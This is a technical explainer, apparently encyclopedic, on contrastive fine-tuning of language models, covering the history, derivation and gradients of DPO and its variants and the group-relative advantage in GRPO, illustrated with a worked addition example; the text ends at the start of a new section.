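# Contrastive fine-tuning of language models on their own better and worse answers

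## What is contrastive fine-tuning, and where did it come from?

Contrastive fine-tuning is a family of methods that train a language model on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The model produces several answers, a judge scores them, and training then makes the better ones more likely relative to the worse ones. Developers do this during post-training, after the model has learned to predict a very large body of text. The two best-known methods are direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses stored pairs of answers, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses groups of freshly sampled answers.

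A small model sampled four times on the prompt "What is 47 + 38?" might answer 85, 75, 715 and 84. The first answer is right. The answer 75 lacks the carried ten, 715 comes from writing the column sums 7 and 15 side by side, and 84 is a slip in the last digit. A developer with an answer key could discard the three wrong answers and train the model to reproduce 85. Contrastive fine-tuning also uses the wrong answers, lowering their probability in the same update that raises the probability of 85. Most of the subject concerns when the wrong answers are worth keeping.

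### Answers as sums of token probabilities

A language model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Such products become tiny for long answers, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

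$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The policy $\pi$ is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. The sum is the answer's log-likelihood.

For the addition problem, we treat each digit as one token and ignore the token that marks the end. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.5 as the first digit and "5" a probability of 0.6 after it, then the correct answer, 85, has probability 0.30 and log-likelihood −0.69 − 0.51 = −1.20. If "7" gets 0.45 and "5" after "7" gets 0.8, then the wrong answer, 75, is more likely, with probability 0.36 and log-likelihood −1.02. The margin is the log-likelihood of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Here it is −0.18, and contrastive training is meant to raise it.

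Training works through the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. A gradient step computes, for every parameter, how a small change would affect the quantity the developer wants to raise, and then shifts all the parameters slightly in the helpful direction. But the same parameters produce every other answer too, so an update that raises one answer moves the others with it, and some of them move up. The answer 84 begins with the same digit as 85. Suppose an update on 85 lifts the probability of a leading "8" from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves the second digit alone. Then 85 climbs from 0.30 to 0.42. If "4" has probability 0.2 after "8", the wrong answer 84 also climbs, from 0.10 to 0.14. (Shared openings are only the most visible route. Parameters carry changes between answers with no words in common, and between prompts.)

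An update can also lower an answer's likelihood. The part that does this is called the negative gradient, and it distinguishes contrastive methods from plain imitation.

### Imitation, judges and the source of the answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitative method, raises the likelihood of example answers written by people or by another model, and it uses no worse answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is SFT on the model's own answers after a judge has discarded the bad ones. In the example, it would train only on 85. Developers also filter other models' answers this way. For part of the SFT data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had language models write several candidate kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, for each task. NVIDIA rejected those that failed to compile or computed wrong numbers, and kept the fastest of the rest.

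The judge can be a person, a fixed rule, or a model, and the score it gives is the reward. NVIDIA's software-engineering training runs hidden tests on the model's code changes and gives a reward of pass or fail. Open-ended requests have no such tests, so in *Ministral 3* (2026) Mistral had a language model grade each answer against a checklist and used the fraction of satisfied items as the reward. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also does the grading on tasks that are hard to verify, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. Another common judge is a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would choose.

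The source of the answers also matters. An answer is on-policy if it was sampled from the current version of the model, and off-policy if it came from an older version or another source. The distinction is less sharp in practice because large training runs generate answers and update the model in parallel, so the model may have changed by the time it is trained on an answer.

### Early methods, 2019 to 2022

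The idea of lowering the scores of bad outputs is older than modern language models. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) placed their method in a family that includes the structured perceptron of 2002, which raises a model's scores for true examples and lowers them for negative ones, often ones the model itself produced. They wanted to reduce repetition. When their language model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attributed much of the repetition to likelihood training itself, and added a penalty of $-\log(1 - p(c))$ for each unwanted token $c$, which shrinks as the token's probability $p(c)$ falls.

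The simpler version penalized tokens that had appeared in the preceding text. The other had the model write its own continuation and penalized every token inside a repeated sequence. This second version is close to contrastive fine-tuning because the model learns from its own bad output, but it used only a repetition rule to identify that output, and its good examples were still human text. It cut repetition substantially in under 1,500 updates.

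Three years later, in *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied the comparison to whole answers. They argued that training on one human-written summary per article doesn't show a model which of two imperfect summaries is better. They had BART, a pretrained text-generation model, write candidate summaries of news articles, and picked the best and worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the human summary. BART gave the better one the higher probability 54.8% of the time, barely above chance. After training on ranked candidates, it did so 79.6% of the time.

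BRIO's loss penalizes the model unless it gives the better of two summaries a higher length-adjusted log-likelihood than the worse one, by a margin that grows with their distance in the ranking. Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary likelihood loss as well, because a model fine-tuned on the contrastive loss alone could no longer write summaries. With both losses, the model's ROUGE-1 score on the CNN/DailyMail news dataset rose from 44.29 to 47.78. However, they used ROUGE both to rank summaries in training and to evaluate the model, so some of that gain may come from learning to score well on ROUGE rather than to summarize better.

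Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, had this worry in mind when they built a similar method, SLiC. They generated candidates once from an already fine-tuned model and scored them by their similarity to the human text in the model's own internal representations. Scoring them this way improved on the fine-tuned model by an average of 3.20%, nearly the same as the 3.26% from scoring by ROUGE. They still measured the results with ROUGE, though, so this only partly addresses the worry. They also compared four ways of using the candidates. A plain pairwise ranking loss gave the largest improvement, 4.27%, and maximizing the expected score gave the smallest, 3.47%. Some versions of SLiC included a term that kept the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. In DPO, the reference model, a frozen copy of the model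 from before the training, serves this purpose.

The methods above need a better answer to compare with the worse one, but users who click "thumbs down" supply only a bad answer. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) draws an alternative to each token of the bad answer from the model's own top predictions, and trains the model to score that alternative higher. After the first round of training, Adolphs and colleagues had the model generate new answers, labelled them with a classifier, and trained it again on the enlarged data. Two rounds of training produced significant gains in tests of safe replies, consistency and open conversation. GRPO runs a much faster version of this loop of generating answers, scoring them and training on the results.

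### DPO, GRPO and the turn to reasoning

Meanwhile, a separate line of work, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had reached products. OpenAI's InstructGPT made it prominent in 2022. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model to score well with that reward model. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. The results were good, but *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the procedure "fiddly".

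DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues released in May 2023, removed most of that machinery by rewriting the same goal as a classification loss on stored pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that adoption took some months, while people worked out suitable data and found that DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates. The chat model Zephyr-β prompted wider use that October, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu models followed. Lambert also notes that a version of SLiC for human feedback came out before DPO but never caught on, for reasons that are hard to determine.

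GRPO (Shao et al., 2024) kept reinforcement learning but simplified it. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the policy's expected reward, and GRPO drops this network. Instead, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains, GRPO compares each answer with the others in a group for the same prompt. In the addition example, 85 scores above the average of its group of four and the other three answers score below it, so the update makes 85 more likely and the others less likely.

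GRPO became famous in 2025 through DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used it with simple automatic rewards for correct answers and correct format, and the model developed long chains of reasoning without any human preference data. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this result with setting off the wide interest in GRPO. Variants soon followed, including GSPO, which works on whole answers rather than token by token. In June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check of the outcome, as the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents.

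### Where the methods sit in current pipelines

Technical reports describe a less orderly sequence of post-training stages than textbook accounts such as *WildTrace* (2026), which gives SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components. Besides the reports from Mistral, DeepSeek and NVIDIA already mentioned, the useful ones are *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

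| Model | Post-training stages, in order |
|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, Think version | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning based on GRPO |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, preliminary Instruct version | SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO |
| *Ministral 3*, Instruct version | SFT, DPO on fresh pairs |
| *Ministral 3*, Reasoning version | SFT, GRPO, DPO on fresh pairs |
| *Nemotron 3 Super*, reinforcement-learning phase | Verifiable rewards, software engineering, RLHF |
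| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | SFT, GRPO, distillation from specialist models |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | SFT and GRPO for each specialist, then distillation into one model |

The Allen Institute and Mistral use DPO for different purposes. The Allen Institute used it on Olmo 3 to add capability before reinforcement learning. The team found that more SFT on reasoning traces from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made Olmo 3 worse, but the same traces helped when they were the chosen answers in DPO pairs with much poorer rejected ones. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 75.8 after SFT to 81.9 after DPO and 83.5 after reinforcement learning. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6 after DPO, then rose to 89.0 after reinforcement learning. The team also reports that reinforcement learning gained more when it followed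 DPO than when it followed SFT directly.

Mistral uses DPO as the last training stage, to improve conversation. Its DPO is on-policy because it samples two answers to each prompt from the current model, which a reward model then ranks. An answer that loops endlessly automatically counts as the worse one, so training still has to remove the repetition that concerned Welleck and colleagues in 2019.

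NVIDIA and DeepSeek do not use DPO in their June 2026 pipelines. Both rely on GRPO (NVIDIA with 16 sampled answers per prompt) and finish with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and more than ten specialist models provide the training signal at every token. Distillation still contains a negative gradient. In NVIDIA's version, each token's weight is the specialist's log-probability minus the model's own, so the update lowers the probability of any sampled token that the model gave a higher probability than the specialist did. Distillation compares the model with a teacher instead of comparing answers with each other as GRPO does, so it does not need several answers per prompt. NVIDIA used one and found no benefit from more.

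Group-based methods have not replaced every alternative. The 7B and 13B models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) went through SFT and DPO, and then PPO with a value model. All the models in the table have openly released weights, so they are weak evidence about what the leading closed laboratories do.

Some form of reinforcement learning is now very common, though. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) calls it a standard stage of post-training and applies it, without a supervised stage, to a finished model. Training on a single set of expert-built programming tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software-engineering benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

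## How does DPO turn two sampled answers into a gradient?

DPO trains a model with a loss on pairs of answers. Its goal is the same as RLHF's, a high reward without much drift from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the loss in a few lines of algebra.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

For a prompt $x$, the goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

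$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$, which sets how strongly drift is penalised.

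Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they merge into a single average:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be another KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It usually doesn't sum to one, but dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and only adds a constant that the policy can't influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

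$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This amounts to multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the answer 85 to "What is 47 + 38?" earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and the reference model gives 85 a probability of 0.30. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is about 7.4, and the probability of 85 rises to 0.76. With $\beta = 1$, it rises only to 0.54. The probabilities of the wrong answers all shrink by the same factor, so 75 stays 3.6 times as likely as 84.

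Nobody can compute this policy directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens. So Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The sum is still there, but it now depends only on the prompt. It drops out once a judge compares two answers to that prompt. DPO describes the judge with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, which gives each answer a number and converts the difference into a probability of winning:

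$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on this difference, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. In the addition example with $\beta = 0.5$, the term $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.465 for 85 and −0.535 for 75. Both are 0.535 below the true rewards of 1 and 0, so their difference is still exactly 1.

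Only likelihoods remain, and a language model can compute those. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and looks for the parameters that make the judge's recorded choices most probable. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

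averaged over the dataset. The quantity $h$ is the margin relative to the reference model: how far the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since training began. Each pair needs four log-likelihoods, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its two in advance and keep only one model in memory, which Lambert notes cuts peak memory use by half.

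### The gradient and its weight

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

To reduce the loss, training updates the policy in the direction opposite to the gradient. The term for $y^+$ raises the probability of the chosen answer, as SFT on that answer would. The term for $y^-$ is the negative gradient, and lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that the rejected answer would be preferred if the policy's implied rewards were the true ones. The reference model affects only this weight, because its likelihoods are constants and have zero gradient.

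At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $h$ is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.27 when $h$ reaches 10 and to about 0.12 when it reaches 20. A pair that has moved the wrong way, to $h = -20$, gets a weight of 0.88. Pairs that training has not yet fixed therefore get more weight than those it has.

Long answers can easily reach an $h$ of 20, which means that the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of nearly 500 million. If both answers have 200 tokens, this takes a rise of about 5% in the probability of each chosen token and a similar fall for each rejected one. Very short answers hardly change the weight. If training raises the probability of the answer 85 from 0.30 to 0.42 and lowers that of 75 from 0.36 to 0.25, the model now ranks the two correctly, but $h$ is only 0.70 and the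 weight is still 0.48.

Only the weight limits the negative gradient. A log-likelihood has no lower bound, so an update that pushed the rejected answer down at constant strength could continue forever. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the model's text degenerate.

The parameter $\beta$, introduced as the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, also controls how quickly the weight in the gradient fades as $h$ grows. The weight falls to 0.12 at $h = 2/\beta$, which is 20 for Rafailov and colleagues' default of $\beta = 0.1$ and 4 for the $\beta = 0.5$ they used for summarization. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, as it does in the original objective.

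The match with the original penalty is only approximate, however. The KL divergence averages over whatever the policy now writes, while the DPO loss depends only on the stored answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, examined the restraint that remains by expanding the loss around the starting point. For DPO the expansion is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{(\beta h)^2}{8}$$

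The linear term widens the margin, and the squared term pulls it back toward the reference model's. This approximation is accurate only while $\beta h$ is small. The full loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so it never penalizes a margin for being too wide.

The weight depends on how far the policy's ranking of the two answers has shifted from the reference model's, not on whether the policy now ranks them correctly. Suppose the reference model put the chosen answer 30 log units behind the rejected one. At $h = 20$ the chosen answer is still 10 behind, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight has already dropped to 0.12. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-likelihood per token for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. They treat this as a defect, but the derivation predicts some of it. The best policy rescales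 the reference model's probabilities, so a good answer that the reference model rarely writes can remain less likely than a common bad one.

### What the variants change

Most DPO variants keep the two directions and change either the weight or the score used to compute it. Tang and colleagues showed that DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC differ only in the curve they apply to $\beta h$. The table extends the comparison to other methods. In it, $m$ is the margin without a reference model, $a$ is the difference in average log-likelihood per token, and $u$ is the distance of one answer's scaled log-ratio from a baseline.

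| Method | What it scores | Strength of the push | When the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratios to the reference model | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | Fades, never quite ends |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | Log-ratios to the reference model | $2\left(\frac{1}{2\beta} - h\right)$ | At $h = \frac{1}{2\beta}$, then reverses |
| SLiC-HF (SLiC with human feedback) | Log-likelihoods | 1, then 0 | At $m = \delta$ |
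| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | Log-likelihoods per token | $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta a)$, divided by each answer's length | Fades, never quite ends |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | One answer's log-ratio | $\lambda\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ | Fades on both sides of the baseline |
| ODPO (DPO with an offset) | Log-ratios to the reference model | $\beta\,\sigma(\Delta - \beta h)$ | Fades later for larger quality gaps |

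The numbers in the third column are not comparable across rows, because each method needs its own learning rate.

**IPO.** A dataset usually records one comparison per pair, so the chosen answer has always won. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model can express a win with probability 1 only as an infinite difference in reward. No finite $\beta$ then keeps the policy near the reference model, and DPO can drift toward always giving the same answer. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues objected to replacing pairwise preferences with a reward for each answer. Their method, IPO, instead uses as the reward the probability of beating an answer drawn from the reference model, which can't exceed 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that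 the same kind of algebra then leads to a squared loss, $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$.

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is $h = 5$. Past that point the gradient changes sign and narrows the margin, whereas DPO would keep widening it. A drawback is that every pair has the same target, which, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, strengthens the signal on pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it on obvious ones. The target is also relative to the reference model's own ranking, so if that model starts with the chosen answer 8 log units behind the rejected one, IPO's loss reaches zero with the chosen answer still 3 behind. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives the general form of this limitation.

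*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted the 2022 SLiC method to preference learning by using human choices to rank the candidates. Its hinge loss, $\max(0, \delta - m)$, pushes at constant strength until the margin $m$ reaches $\delta$ and then stops. The paper sets $\delta$ to 1, so the push on 85 against 75 would end once 85 was 2.7 times as likely as 75. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by more than $\delta$ gets no contrastive push, whereas DPO starts every pair with a push of 0.5. A supervised term on a good answer keeps the model near its starting point, so SLiC-HF doesn't need to hold a second model in memory. Tang and colleagues' version of SLiC drops this term and restores the reference model.

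In SimPO, Meng and colleagues also removed the reference model, and they replaced each answer's total log-likelihood with its average per token. They wanted training to use the same quantity that roughly guides generation, and totals penalize long answers for having more tokens. In the gradient, each answer's direction is divided by its length, so each token in a chosen answer of 100 tokens gets four times the weight of each token in a rejected answer of 400, instead of equal weight. When they removed the length division, the model drifted toward longer and worse answers.

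SimPO also adds a target margin $\gamma$. With the typical values $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a pair whose answers have equal average log-probabilities per token gets a weight of 0.73. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the chosen answer's average is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's. The loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point, but Meng and colleagues measured little drift, which they attributed to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models.

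KTO's judge labels single answers as good or bad, so it needs no pairs. KTO compares each answer's log-ratio to the reference model with a baseline that estimates how far the policy has drifted overall. Training then raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones. The weight is largest near the baseline and shrinks on both sides of it, so an answer that the policy scores very wrongly gets only a small update, whereas DPO gives such cases its largest weight. KTO may therefore suffer less from mislabelled answers, but it may also neglect hard ones. *MR-Align* (2025) notes that separate weights for the two labels help when one is much more common.

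DPO gives a pair the same starting weight whether the chosen answer is slightly better or vastly better. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) subtract an offset $\Delta$ inside the sigmoid. The offset grows with the difference between the two answers' scores. With $\Delta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a pair starts at a weight of 0.88 and needs $h = 20$ to come down to 0.5. They compared the method with DPO on steering movie reviews toward positive sentiment and on avoiding toxic text, using three dataset sizes for each. The offset version produced between 57% and 100% of the best trade-offs between reward and drift. It had more information than DPO, which didn't use the size of the score difference.

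*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar offset by adding the ratings to the reward in the original objective. It also proposes a second loss, which keeps DPO's term and adds a squared penalty that pulls $\beta h$ toward the measured rating gap, giving each pair a finite target. The paper's theory explains why ratings should help. In the guarantee it cites for DPO, the number of pairs needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Verdicts are nearly certain whether the reward gap is 10 or 12, so they provide almost no information for telling the two gaps apart.

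Experiments do not settle which weight is best. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with each method and measured how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after correcting for length. SimPO won 32.1% of the time, DPO 26.8%, KTO 24.5%, SLiC-HF 24.1% and IPO 20.3%, against 17.1% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical prompts, the same SimPO model scored 21.0%, below the 22.6% for CPO, a method that adds a supervised term and uses no reference model. *KTO* (2024) reports that KTO does as well as or better than methods that use pairs. Papers that introduce a method tend to find that it wins. Tang and colleagues compared several of the curves and got similar trade-offs once they had tuned $\beta$ for each. Lambert judges the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and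 the data, which seems the safer reading.

### What the derivation assumes

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and therefore puts answers in a consistent order. If raters prefer a short answer to a thorough one, the thorough one to a witty one, and the witty one to the short one, no set of scores fits. Disagreement between raters causes similar trouble, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) warns that averaging it away as noise can hide failures that affect a minority of them. Automatic checkers cause the opposite problem because they are too consistent. If an answer key ranks 85 above 75 every time, fitting that certainty pushes the reward difference to infinity. *Cal-DPO* (2024) lists not needing the Bradley–Terry model as a possible advantage of IPO and SLiC.

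Even a perfectly consistent judge's verdict shows only which answer is better, not whether either is good. If 75 and 715 are both wrong, a judge who had to choose might reasonably pick 75 because it is closer to the correct answer, and DPO would then push up the probability of 75. Viano and colleagues argue that contrast is justified only when one answer is good and the other is poor.

The proof requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero. Language models formally satisfy this, since they never assign exactly zero to a token. In practice the requirement is much stronger, because the data must include the kinds of answers that the trained policy will write. Training on two answers out of $10^{500}$ leaves the rest unconstrained. Because $h$ is a difference, it can grow while both answers become less likely, and probability then moves to answers that no judge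 has seen. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies this drop in the likelihood of both answers, which is called likelihood displacement.

Stored pairs from other models widen the gap. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the pairs as the reference model. When that model isn't available, as in their dialogue experiment, where the pairs came from an unknown model, they run SFT on the chosen answers and use the resulting model as the reference. This brings the reference model closer to the data, but it can't add answers that the dataset lacks.

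The algebra behind DPO finds the best distribution for each prompt separately, but one network has to serve every prompt with the same parameters. The derivation therefore needs to assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the best policy, as Viano and colleagues state explicitly. The proof that DPO matches the original goal also concerns the minimum of the loss. With one verdict per pair and a flexible enough model, the loss has no minimum, so the result depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, neither of which appears in the derivation. In a controlled experiment, Tang and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell during training under every curve they tried.

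These failures do not always hurt DPO's results. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO solves the original problem by having GPT-2-large, a small 2019 model, continue movie reviews, and they used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and made six pairs from each set. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given amount of drift, beating PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward. The classifier always chose the more positive text, so its labels did not follow the Bradley–Terry model either. But the pairs came from the reference model itself, so coverage was about as good as it can be.

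## How does reinforcement learning make the same comparison?

DPO starts from pairs of answers that a judge has already ranked, while reinforcement learning starts from single answers, each with its own reward, and trains the model to maximize the average reward. Developers add a comparison by subtracting the average reward from each answer's reward, which gives below-average answers a negative weight.

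### Subtracting the average

The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The average reward on a prompt is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ over all possible answers. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

because $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a developer can estimate it from a few samples. Each answer contributes the direction that raises its log-likelihood, multiplied by its reward. The calculation never differentiates the reward, so any kind of judge will do.

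With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. If the model answers "What is 47 + 38?" with 85, 75, 715 and 84, only 85 contributes. Apart from its size, the update is the same as the one rejection-sampling fine-tuning would make on that batch.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the extra term is $b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. That average is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and it is zero because the sum is always 1. The baseline affects only how much the estimate varies between samples. With the group's average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, 85 gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. Raising the probability of the leading "8" still makes 84 more likely along with 85, but the same update now also lowers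 the probability of 84 directly.

The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer it is applied to, but the group average includes that answer's own reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows why this is harmless. If each answer's baseline is the average of the other three rewards, the weights become 1 for 85 and −1/3 for each wrong answer. These are 4/3 times the earlier weights, and adjusting the learning rate can cancel that constant factor.

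### GRPO's advantage and its contrastive form

GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is the square root of their average squared distance from $\mu$.

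For the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer, 85, therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so GRPO lowers the probability of the "5" in 75 as well as the "7", although only the "7" is wrong. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

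With right-or-wrong rewards, the update has a simpler form. Let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction that raises answer $i$'s log-likelihood, which statisticians call its score. Let $\hat p$ be the fraction of the group that is correct. Then $\mu = \hat p$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Before the division by $\sigma$, each correct answer has weight $1-\hat p$ and each incorrect one $-\hat p$. Averaging over the group gives

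$$\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,\bar s_+ - (1-\hat p)\,\hat p\,\bar s_- = \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average score among the right answers, and $\bar s_-$ is the average among the wrong ones. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves GRPO's update:

$$g = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

In the example, the update is 0.433 times the difference between the score of 85 and the average score of 75, 715 and 84. The right answer has as much weight as the three wrong ones combined. The difference between the mean scores of the right and wrong answers equals the average score difference over every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one, so GRPO implicitly compares 85 with each wrong answer and gives the three pairs equal weight.

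The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, which makes the scores per-token averages. The update still contrasts better answers with worse ones, but each token in a long wrong answer gets a weaker push than each token in a short wrong answer. The contrast also remains with graded rewards, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. The update therefore puts the same total weight on raising above-average answers as on lowering below-average ones.

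Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, so the policy drifts from the version that generated them. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and clips it as PPO does. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that the clipped objective uses $\min(\rho, 1+\epsilon)$ for tokens in correct answers and $\max(\rho, 1-\epsilon)$ for tokens in incorrect ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the push on the "8" in 85 stops once its probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, and the push on the "7" in 75 stops once its probability has fallen from 0.45 to 0.36. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, clipping does not block the push that brings it back. On the first step every ratio is 1, so the formula for $g$ is exact. Clipping measures change from the policy that sampled the current batch,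 whereas DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model. In GRPO, a separate KL penalty, if developers use one, restrains the policy over a whole run.

### How much each prompt counts

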